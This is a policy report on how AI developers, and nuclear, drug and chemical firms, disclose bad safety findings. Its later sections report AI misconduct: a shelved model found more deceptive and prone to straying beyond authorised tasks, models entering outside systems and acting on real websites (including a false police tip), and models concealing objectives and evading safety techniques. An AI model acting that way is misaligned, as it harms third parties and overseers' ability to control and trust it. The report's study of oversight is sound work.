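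The developer should also say whether it chose its thresholds before or after running the test. In one of the standard's examples, the developer decides in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model can't solve laboratory problems as an expert would, because novices with some science training reach 60%. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that it can, so the developer would have to test further. An easy test can therefore provide real reassurance about a weak model. Once models pass the easy tests, developers have to rely on harder tests whose results are more open to argument.

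McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM alone to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could meet every criterion with a badly flawed test, as long as it gave readers enough information to find the flaws. STREAM is also insufficient for uplift studies, which need more detail about the participants. It addresses part of the sceptics' complaint, since readers can find out how hard the testers tried, but it doesn't translate a test score into a level of risk.

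### Tokyo Electric's 15.7-metre wave

Hatz argues that comparing very different technologies can still be useful, because one industry's failures can be a warning to the other. The Fukushima disaster is such a warning. It also shows that nuclear risk estimates can be much less reliable than sceptics suggest when they contrast nuclear power with AI.

Before the Fukushima disaster, safety studies in Japan had provisionally put the chance of core damage at 1 in a million per reactor per year, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries*, which contains interim findings from a government inquiry. For Japan's 54 reactors, that implied about one damaged core every 18,500 years. In March 2011, three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down within days of each other.

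Multiplying the chances of separate failures gives the right answer only if the failures are unrelated. If three generators each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together only once in a million attempts. But if a flood that could stop all three comes once in 1,000 years, the one-in-a-million figure hardly matters. At Fukushima, the tsunami knocked out nearly all the power supplies at once. Japan's preparations for severe accidents had concentrated on mechanical failures and human error inside the plants, and left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

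The worldwide meltdown rate was also higher than such estimates suggest. By the end of 2011, at least five power reactors, including those at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had melted down in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of operation, or about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years. Chernobyl's design, however, was very different from most.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plant, had some warning. In 2002 an engineering society's new method raised the estimated height of the largest tsunami expected there from 3.1 to 5.7 metres. The method used only tsunamis with reliable records, which went back about 300 or 400 years, so it could miss one that came once in 1,000 years.

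In 2008 TEPCO recalculated the possible tsunami height using a government assessment of future earthquakes and got 15.7 metres. A separate calculation, based on research into a tsunami in 869, gave more than 9 metres. TEPCO doubted both results and did not start building new defences. Its analysts had based the higher figure on an earthquake model from a different part of the coast, and the company considered the research on the 869 tsunami inconclusive.

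TEPCO gave the nuclear regulator its 2008 tsunami modelling results on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami, and did not make them public, according to *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*, a news report from August 2011. The Hindu reported that the briefing paper mentioned waves of up to 10 metres, so it is unclear whether officials saw the 15.7-metre figure from the modelling. The actual wave was about 14 metres high, and the plant's defences were designed for about 6. Yoshinori Moriyama, a senior official at the regulator, said that TEPCO should have reported and published the results earlier. The company replied that the work was a voluntary "trial analysis" that assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of the wave's source, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *tepco rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*.

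An AI developer could raise similar doubts about a bad uplift result, arguing that the testers assumed an unusually determined attacker, that the harmless test task was a poor substitute for the real one, and that nobody knew how likely an attack was. Those doubts might be reasonable, as TEPCO's may have been. Nuclear power and AI differ less than they first appear to, because the most important nuclear finding in this case was also disputed and had no agreed probability.

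### What the directors should have done

Japanese courts have ruled both ways on whether TEPCO's managers had to act on the estimate. Shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf for more than ¥23 trillion (about $160 billion), and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay ¥13.3 trillion. The court held that the government's earthquake assessment was scientifically reliable and that the executives therefore had to protect the plant. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the court said they could have finished the work in about two years. It noted that engineers had already made some rooms watertight at other plants and in parts of Fukushima.

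In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the order. Its presiding judge, Toshikazu Kino, said TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment was not a strong enough basis for requiring rapid construction, according to Nuclear Engineering International. He called the tsunami "not foreseeable". The shareholders' lawyer said he would take the case to the Supreme Court.

That March, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two former vice presidents on charges of professional negligence, according to *News Watch*, a publication of the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. The group complains that executives had delayed and rejected protective measures that employees wanted and an executive committee had already approved.

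Japan's Supreme Court also ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable to victims of the disaster. Lower courts are still following that decision. In September 2026 an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million to 103 people but did not hold the state responsible (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026). The court said there was a substantial possibility the accident could have happened anyway.

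The judges in the shareholders' case were deciding whether the executives had to protect the plant, which is a harder question than whether they should have told the regulator. Somebody could agree with the High Court that the estimate didn't justify immediate construction and still think officials should have received it in 2008. The officials would have had more than two years to question it, commission another study or order cheaper precautions such as watertight doors.

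The regulator's staff might not have used the time well. The inquiry found that the regulator had not done enough to develop their expertise, so they might have accepted the company's doubts. A duty to report a bad AI result would have the same weakness if nobody at the agency could tell a serious problem from a poor test.

The size of the first award also shows a danger in combining the two duties. If writing down an alarming estimate could make executives personally liable for trillions of yen, some companies will avoid making the estimate. A rule for AI could require developers to run certain tests and report the results, and leave it to a separate process to decide how they should have responded.

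### No licence and no finished product

The United States requires advance approval for reactors and drugs but not for AI models. An official who received an alarming AI test result might therefore know very little about the model, and would have no licence to suspend.

The chemical industry offers a partial answer, because chemical companies must report substantial risks whether or not they hold a licence. A filing rule like Europe's can also give officials the background they need, but it can't replace the power to stop a release.

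According to Hatz, some researchers want AI developers to prove in advance that their risks are below a set level, as nuclear operators must. That would give regulators much more control. It would also bring back the problem of calculating the risk, so an AI regulator would probably have to define its limits by capabilities and safeguards rather than by a level of risk.

Models also change much faster than reactors or drugs. Dave and colleagues say this makes an audit before release "a moving target". A chemical plant normally updates its risk management plan every five years, and a developer that replaced its model every three months would go through 20 models in that time. A three-month uplift study would produce results about a model that the developer was about to replace.

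Some results stay valid longer than others, though. A finding that a model is dangerous should normally apply to its successors until the developer shows otherwise, because a newer model is usually at least as capable as the last one. A reassuring finding should expire when the developer makes a significant change. Incident reports stay useful longer, because a regulator can learn from a monitoring failure even after the company has retired the model involved. Several generations of models may also have the same broken safeguard, just as other plants might have had the same faulty sensors as Byron.

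### Trade secrets and copied weights

Dangerous-capability tests can reveal how far ahead a developer is. A high score for designing experiments may worry a biosecurity official, but it also shows customers and competitors that the model is good at science. A utility that reports a broken pump reveals little of commercial value. Drug companies do disclose commercially valuable results, but patents often protect their products. AI developers depend more on keeping their methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment show.

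This is a better argument for graded disclosure than for keeping results from a regulator. Nuclear engineers have also had to protect secrets while sharing safety lessons. A historical study that Hatz reviewed found that the United States could share complex nuclear safety technology with rival countries only with close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An AI agency would need the same trust from developers and would lose it after one serious leak.

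A more fundamental difference is that models are easy to copy. Regulators can shut down a reactor or recall a drug, but once somebody has published or stolen a model's weights, any number of people can keep copies, and regulators who get a report afterwards can't recall them. Hatz notes that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Because a released model can be difficult to recall, it is more important to report a dangerous result before release, particularly if the developer plans to let people download the model. A late report could still help others prepare. For example, companies that screen DNA orders could learn what kind of request to look for. Chemicals can also be difficult to recall. DuPont could not retrieve the PFOA that had reached local drinking water, although PFOA does not copy itself.

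### Harm that nobody can insure

A nuclear plant contains a limited amount of fuel, and a chemical plant's operator can base its worst-case scenario on the largest vessel. An engineered disease could keep spreading, so nobody can set a comparable upper limit on the damage. Insurers would struggle to price such a risk, and investors would learn little from a warning that losses might exceed the company's insurance.

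Nuclear accidents are not fully insurable either. The $160 billion that TEPCO's shareholders claimed is about ten times the $16.3 billion available for an American accident under the Price-Anderson Act. Some researchers in Hatz's review still see nuclear law as a possible model for AI, because it makes the operator responsible for an accident, requires insurance up to a limit and may leave the government to cover part of the rest.

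The arrangement works better for reactors because insurers can inspect the plants and draw on decades of accident and equipment records. AI insurers have much less information. They can't calculate a fair price for catastrophic cover from test scores alone, but reports of near misses and failed safeguards would at least help them charge a careless developer more than a careful one.

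## Do companies report bad safety news when the choice is theirs?

Insurers can only price the risks they hear about, and investors and officials also depend on companies to tell them about risks. Under the investor's test, a company's managers and lawyers decide whether a bad safety result is important enough to announce. Supporters of fixed triggers, substantial-risk reports and full reports to regulators all suspect that companies given that choice would keep quiet too often.

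It's usually hard to check whether a company has reported bad safety news, because outsiders can't see what it left out. Rejected drugs are an exception, because FDA researchers can compare the agency's written reasons for turning a drug down with the company's own announcement of the rejection.

### What drug companies leave out

Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and five colleagues made this comparison in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015). They took the 61 applications that the agency's drug centre had initially turned down between August 2008 and June 2013. They split the complete response letters into 687 separate statements about problems with the drugs, and then looked for the same problems in the companies' press releases. Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*,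 gives the main results:

| What the FDA told the company | Times in the letters | Times in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason for the rejection | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| A problem with how well the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| A problem with the drug's safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| The company needs to run a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| More patients died among those taking the drug | 7 | 1 (14%) |

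Most companies announced the rejection. They issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters, and another 13 press releases mentioned none of the FDA's reasons. Lurie called the press releases typically accurate but incomplete, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2015). The FDA used stronger language in 2025, when it started publishing rejection letters and cited the study right after saying that companies often "misrepresent" its reasons. But the researchers had counted omissions, and an omission is not always misleading, which is partly why Sanofi won its case.

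Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, object that the study doesn't show how many of the 687 reasons were material, or how many of the companies had to file reports with the SEC. Most investors wouldn't care if a company left out a complaint about the wording of a label. The two lawyers, who write for a drug industry audience, also note that the researchers worked for an agency that had for years wanted to publish the letters.

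The results partly support these lawyers. A new trial can delay a drug for years, and companies mentioned a demand for one about four times as often as the average reason. But if materiality explained all the omissions, more than one of the seven press releases should have mentioned the extra deaths. Seven letters are too few for a reliable rate, and some of the extra deaths may have been due to chance, but a patient taking the same drug in another trial would still have wanted to know about them.

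Investors who also read the SEC filings learned little more. Including the filings raised the number of matching reasons from 93 to 101, according to *Reasons for FDA Drug Rejections Hidden from Investors and Public*, an article on a law firm's website.

Two of Lurie's co-authors later worked on a study that did separate listed companies from private ones, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021). It examined 103 letters in which the FDA had refused to review an application, usually because important evidence was missing. The study counted even a partial mention as disclosure, and found that companies disclosed 16 of the letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

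Whether a company was publicly traded made a large difference. Companies traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters (33%). Private companies disclosed one of 35, and that company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Small companies disclosed 11 of 51 letters and large ones five of 51, as one would expect if a refusal matters more to a firm with few products.

This is good evidence that securities law makes companies disclose more, though the listed companies may also have been working on more important drugs. It is also evidence that the law leaves a lot out, because two-thirds of the listed companies' rejection letters stayed private. The letters that the FDA has published since 2025 show discrepancies with what one company, Corcept Therapeutics, told its investors, according to PharmaVoice. The FDA released 14 more letters in July 2026, three months after pausing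 publication, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*.

### Four AI incidents out of 307

No agency has a full set of AI test results to compare with what developers publish, but researchers can check whether companies tell investors about AI incidents that journalists have already reported.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from news reports. They could link 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each linked incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and Forms 8-K for the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

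| Most specific disclosure within a year | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Companies therefore disclosed at most seven of the incidents, or 2.3%. The three legal cases are doubtful, because a second person who classified them independently put each in a different category. To check whether their searches had missed any disclosures, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found none.

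Most of the incidents that companies disclosed to investors had cost money or led to legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment for Cruise. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

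Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents (5%) and four of the 215 mildest (2%), but these numbers are too small to show whether companies disclose severe incidents more often. The study could have reliably detected a difference only if the disclosure rate for severe incidents had been about 13% or higher.

The general warnings were often a poor match for what had happened. Only 84 of the 278 covered both the kind of technology and the kind of harm. For example, a warning that chatbots may infringe copyright would have counted as related to a case in which a chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself. This helps explain why Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had covered the relevant risk in about half of cases. They also accepted general warnings, but sorted them differently.

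Chincholikar and Chawla stress that none of this proves a breach of the law. Most of the incidents were probably too small to affect the value of Alphabet or Meta, which together account for more than half the sample. Investors could also have read about them in the news, and the study did not cover earnings calls or company blogs. The researchers excluded another 243 incidents involving private companies, so readers can infer little about OpenAI or Anthropic from the results. Still, anyone who relied on SEC filings to track AI incidents would have missed nearly all of them.

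### What developers leave out of model reports

Model reports are a better test of what AI developers choose to disclose, because they contain the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. In early 2025, no American law required developers to publish these reports.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard McCaslin helped write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now long out of date. Two reviewers scored most of the tests independently, and the companies could object before the scores became final.

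Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met. No report met the remaining seven. None gave an example question, fully explained how the testers had brought out the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions. The reporting on individual tests met fewer criteria than these combined figures suggest. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only eight of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google's was five of 19.

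One of Google's omissions made its model look less capable. Google's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests showed a modest improvement, but it left out the scores of human experts. Reed and colleagues added those scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. A biosecurity official would probably care much more about the comparison with experts.

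OpenAI's report had a similar problem, but for a more innocent reason. It used an easy version of a virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better than o1. When the test's creators tried a harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. They did not publish their advice to use the harder version until after OpenAI's report came out.

The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and each included useful details that the others lacked. Google gave margins of error for the virology test, for example, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores. So it would be unfair to conclude that they were hiding bad news. But Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies that disclosed a lot. Some competitors had published too little about their biology and chemistry tests to compare, or no report at all for their main models.

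A summary like Google's might satisfy California's current law even if it left out the experts' scores, because the law doesn't specify what a developer must compare its results with.

### When reporting is compulsory

A legal duty doesn't guarantee disclosure either. DuPont withheld its 1981 blood tests from the EPA for almost 20 years while a reporting law was in force. Clinical trials are a broader test, because US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing.

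In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% on time or late, according to HealthDay (2020), which leaves about 1,500 trials with no results on the site. The researchers found that compliance was not improving, and thought this was probably because regulators did not enforce the law.

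Drug companies were more likely to report trial results on time than universities, hospitals and governments, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail* (2020). Trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to meet the deadline. Large companies can pay staff to track deadlines, so a reporting law might work better for leading AI developers than it has for the average trial sponsor.

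A later study covers only universities. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* looked at 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, some of which the law may not have covered. Researchers had posted results in a registry for 46% of the trials and had made results public in some form within five years for 81%, mostly in journals, where publication helps an academic's career.

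Under a weakly enforced duty, results were reported for about two trials in three. When disclosure was voluntary, drug companies disclosed fewer than one in six of the refusal letters that Chahal and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough because trial results are often good news, whereas refusals never are.

The duty also makes it possible to count missing results, even when it isn't enforced. Sponsors have to register their trials as well, so DeVito and colleagues had a list of the results that should exist and could count those that were missing. Nobody outside the company has such a list for dangerous-capability evaluations. If a developer ran 50 tests and published 30, outsiders wouldn't know about the other 20. A rule requiring developers to register important tests in advance would reveal such gaps, even if the results stayed confidential.

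### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The case is similar to a failed drug trial.

OpenAI's staff learned of the internal safety test results before the public, which found out on September 28 from a Wall Street Journal story. Reuters summarised the story in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

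Investors had no SEC filing to consult because OpenAI was a private company. Two weeks earlier, it had ruled out going public that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Its shareholders may have heard about the model directly.

Regulators may not have received the results either. The European file isn't due until a model goes on the market, and this one never did. The quarterly summaries California requires might have mentioned the model, but only if OpenAI was using it internally.

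The drug industry would have disclosed some of this in more detail. When a drug trial fails, outsiders can usually see which endpoint the drug missed and by how much. Jain said that the model had failed, but a phrase like "company standards" doesn't show which scores would have been good enough. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. To judge how much had improved in those seven weeks, an outsider would need both models' results on the same tests.

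If OpenAI had been a listed company, the investor's test would probably have required some disclosure, at least once the company had told investors about its plans for the model, because dropping a flagship product shortly before launch can cost a lot of revenue. If OpenAI had instead responded to the same bad results by adding some monitoring and releasing the model on schedule, revenue would have held up, and its lawyers could more easily have decided that the results were immaterial. Yet the public would have had more reason to worry than it did about a model that was never released.

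### When Anthropic's incidents became public

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed several incidents that California's law probably didn't require it to make public. Between July 30 and September 9, it published accounts of four cases in which its models had entered outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On October 9, it reported that its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites.

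The best-documented dates are for the false tip to the Philadelphia police:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | The model sends the tip |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers it |
| Early October | Anthropic tells the police |
| October 9 | Anthropic tells the public |

Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip, then less than three weeks to publish. In this case, the company's failure to look caused much more delay than its freedom to decide what to disclose.

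Anthropic's disclosure is evidence that developers sometimes report bad news when the law doesn't force them to. But the company had reasons to publish besides openness. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and after that, journalists and officials were looking for similar cases. The owners of the affected websites might also have gone public.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, as was the only private company that disclosed an FDA letter in the study by Chahal and colleagues. If a company publishes an incident before selling shares, investors will find it much harder to claim later that the company hid it from them.

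The public record is biased because outsiders mostly see incidents that a company both discovered and chose to reveal. A careful, open developer can therefore look worse than one that never checks its logs.

### Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors

Weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the company's lawyers would describe the possible end of civilisation as a risk to investors. The risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its own filing to risk factors.

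Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says this concern exists inside the company too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes more specific warnings. The harm from an AI catastrophe may be more than any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Anthropic's models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. And because the models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, their misbehaviour could undermine that work.

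Axios reported on October 26, the day of the filing, that Anthropic had also disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Leaving this out would have been legally risky, since courts in California let investors sue when a company warns that something could happen without saying that it already has.

Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that American markets benefit from making companies set out their risks clearly before they sell shares. Others would say that Anthropic's long list of warnings mainly protects the company, because if its shares collapse after a disaster, it can point out that it warned investors.

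The law gives companies good reason to list more risks than necessary. Congress protects many corporate forecasts from shareholder lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, but courts may still take the warnings into account. Shareholders may sue over a missing risk, but probably not over an unnecessary one. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a wide range of risks when they go public.

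Warnings also become less useful as more companies copy them, because an investor can't use a copied warning to tell a dangerous company from a safe one. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* analyses more than 30,000 annual reports and finds that the share of companies naming AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies warned about AI without mentioning it in the description of their business. In 2024 the average company devoted fewer than three sentences to AI risks.

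Anthropic's filing is much more detailed, but some of its warnings are more informative than others. Investors learn little new from the one about existential risk, because the company has discussed that danger for years. The warning is also hard to use because it gives no probability, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes. The warning about models concealing their objectives is more useful because it describes a change in Anthropic's own products, so a competitor whose models had not changed in this way could not honestly copy it.

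Length can obscure information like this. The risk factors run to 69,800 words, which would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Readers also can't tell from the page counts whether Anthropic is riskier than SpaceX or has just disclosed its risks more thoroughly.

Later filings will be a better test, because once Anthropic is listed, it will have to update its risk factors as its models change. If a new evaluation shows much greater dangers and the company repeats the old wording in its next annual report, investors will have reason to think the warnings mainly protect the company.

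### A second prospectus for the public

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that even a perfect prospectus would be only half the answer. He writes that Anthropic describes harms to society as possible costs to itself. The company also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

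Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about how its products could harm everyone else. He suggests modeling its contents on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. The register records who was harmed by each risk and whether remedies are ready. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material.

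The statement would also cover human oversight. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people may supervise AI badly when under pressure to be productive. Chakravorti wants the company to report what has worked, including who checks the AI's output and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that shareholders need this information too, because the cost of checking an AI's work reduces the savings that customers are paying for.

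The statement could build on a legal duty Anthropic already has. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against a wider public purpose. Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts rather than the results.

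The proposal addresses the main weakness of the investor's test, since it would cover harm that shareholders never pay for. It is less well suited to catastrophic risk. Chakravorti's three examples are past harms caused by other organisations' systems. A developer could add its uplift results and a worst-case statement like the one chemical plants file. The public would learn more about possible disasters from these than from a register of past harms.

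A public statement would also need rules about what it must include. Drug companies announced most of their FDA rejections but left out 86% of the agency's reasons. A developer that could choose what to put in its Public Risk Statement might be just as selective.

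## Does publishing safety findings help attackers?

A company may leave a danger out of its public reports to protect its reputation or to protect the public. Publishing true information can help someone cause harm, a risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an "information hazard" in 2011. He pointed out that this can happen in more than one way. A recipe for a weapon is dangerous because of its details, but a report that somebody has found a new kind of weapon can be dangerous even without details, by showing others that the idea is worth pursuing.

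The harm from publishing also depends on what attackers can already find out. Withholding a fact they could work out in an afternoon does little to protect anyone, and it may leave the people in danger knowing less than the attackers do.

### Chemical plants' worst cases

Chemical plants had to send the EPA their first risk management plans by June 21, 1999. The EPA had intended to put the full plans online, including the worst-case scenarios, so that people could look up their local plants. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that this would give terrorists a list of targets. The EPA dropped the idea in late 1998, but anyone could still have requested the whole database under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it.

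In August 1999, the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (U.S. Congress, 1999) barred officials from giving the public the worst-case sections while the government studied the risk. It also required most plants to hold a public meeting about their scenarios within 180 days, according to *New Requirements For Some POTWs to Hold Public Meetings* (1999), written by NACWA for the sewage utilities it represents.

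The Justice Department assessed the terrorism risk and concluded in April 2000 that posting the data would make an attack more likely, because anyone could search anonymously for the plants where a release would harm the most people. The EPA studied the benefits and expected publicity to encourage companies to make their plants safer.

EPA and DOJ (2000) issued the final rule that August, and it was a compromise. The government opened 55 reading rooms in federal buildings. Each month, a visitor with identification can read the scenarios for up to 10 plants anywhere in the country, plus those for plants near the visitor's home or workplace. Visitors can take notes but can't make copies.

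These limits hinder an attacker much more than a resident, because a resident needs the scenarios of only a few nearby plants, while an attacker looking for the deadliest target would want to compare all of them. About 15,000 plants had filed plans, so reading them all at 10 a month would take one person 125 years. But the rule did not restrict access to the plants' locations, chemicals or quantities, and the EPA publishes the tables for working out how far a gas can travel. An attacker with this information and a population map could roughly rank the plants without visiting a reading room.

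The EPA later set up an online search tool for the unrestricted parts of the plans, such as accident histories. It took the tool down in 2025, after industry groups had called it a security risk. The Data Liberation Project, which requests and publishes government records, had already posted a copy of this data online. Removing the tool therefore did little to stop a determined attacker, but everyone else lost the easiest official source.

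Residents' groups object that people can't prepare for a danger they have never heard of. Someone who doesn't know a nearby plant holds chlorine has no reason to travel to a federal building and ask. The reading rooms are also harder to use for people who don't have time to visit during office hours.

The law lets officials use the worst-case data for their work, but the police officers and firefighters who reach an accident first may never have seen it. They may have only minutes to learn about a plant that an attacker could study for months. In 2017 Hurricane Harvey cut the power to an Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, and chemicals that needed refrigeration caught fire. Arkema had declined to publish the plant's chemical inventory, partly on security grounds. Responders who breathed the smoke sued the company, alleging that it had not warned them how dangerous the smoke was.

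### Nuclear documents after September 2001

The NRC had traditionally published more than the law required. Shortly after the September 11, 2001, attacks, it temporarily shut its online public library and removed documents that might help terrorists. It did so again in October 2004, according to *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information* (2005), by Karen Cyr, the agency's general counsel, and Luis Reyes, its top manager.

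After that, staff screened documents before publishing them. If they found something sensitive, they generally withheld the whole document. But anyone who requested one under the Freedom of Information Act was entitled to a line-by-line review and to any harmless parts. People could therefore read the harmless parts of a withheld document only if they knew it existed and asked for it.

Some information is useful to both attackers and the public. Cyr and Reyes point out that terrorists could exploit a nuclear plant's evacuation routes, but that an evacuation plan may fail if the public has never seen it.

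From late 2004, the NRC withheld every document that operators sent it about fire protection and emergency planning, without screening any of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists learned of this only in July 2014 (Lochbaum 2015, *NRC Restores Public Access to Information*). Fire is a serious danger at nuclear plants. In 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at Browns Ferry in Alabama started a fire that disabled much of the plant's safety equipment. For nearly ten years, outsiders could not use the operators' own documents to check how well plants were protected against fire.

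In November 2014 the group and four other organisations asked the NRC to end the blanket policy, but not to release sensitive details. By then the NRC and the operators had agreed on what counted as sensitive and had a procedure for marking it. In June 2015 the commissioners voted unanimously to restore public access to many documents, including ones on other subjects, and to keep withholding the sensitive ones.

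Lochbaum, who wrote the request, accepts that the NRC had no such definition or procedure when it adopted the policy. But the policy stayed in place after that excuse no longer applied, and the agency reviewed it only after outsiders complained. AI regulators are now in about the same position as the NRC in 2004, since there is no agreement on exactly which test details are dangerous. They may have to withhold too much at first, but they could set each broad restriction to expire on a fixed date unless somebody makes the case for renewing it.

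### The encryption warning of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) said AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now used to keep online data private. The agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

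The government did not say which algorithms had the weakness. Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards two days earlier, so it was unclear whether the NSA was referring to that attack. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and called the matter a "big deal". Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, reports that Prince suggested in a post he later deleted that it was worse than breaking RSA-2048, a common encryption standard.

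Anthropic and OpenAI gave more details on December 5, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography. Both had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's earlier announcement. The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the algorithms.

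Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, issued a supportive statement the same day. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official assuring people they did not need to hoard food.

The companies had a strong case for keeping the methods secret, because replacing cryptography takes years. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, so many other organisations will still be exposed after they have switched. But secrecy helps those organisations only if they can switch before somebody else finds the same weaknesses. Those organisations also needed some immediate warning, because spies can collect encrypted messages now and read them later.

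The case for withholding the reassuring facts until Saturday is much weaker. An attacker would have learned little from a statement on Wednesday that the discoveries were unrelated to Anthropic's earlier paper. Sabin argues that without those facts, prominent people made alarming guesses, and that the public may be slower to believe the next warning.

Developers have to be careful when they reassure people, though. If only three families of algorithms could be affected and a company publicly rules out two, attackers can infer that the third is affected.

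### Other companies' investors

The cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours that week. Bitcoin fell below $51,000 on December 3, its lowest price since August 2024 (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*). The price had been falling since September, so the warning explains only part of the slump.

MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps* (2026) reported these share price movements early that day:

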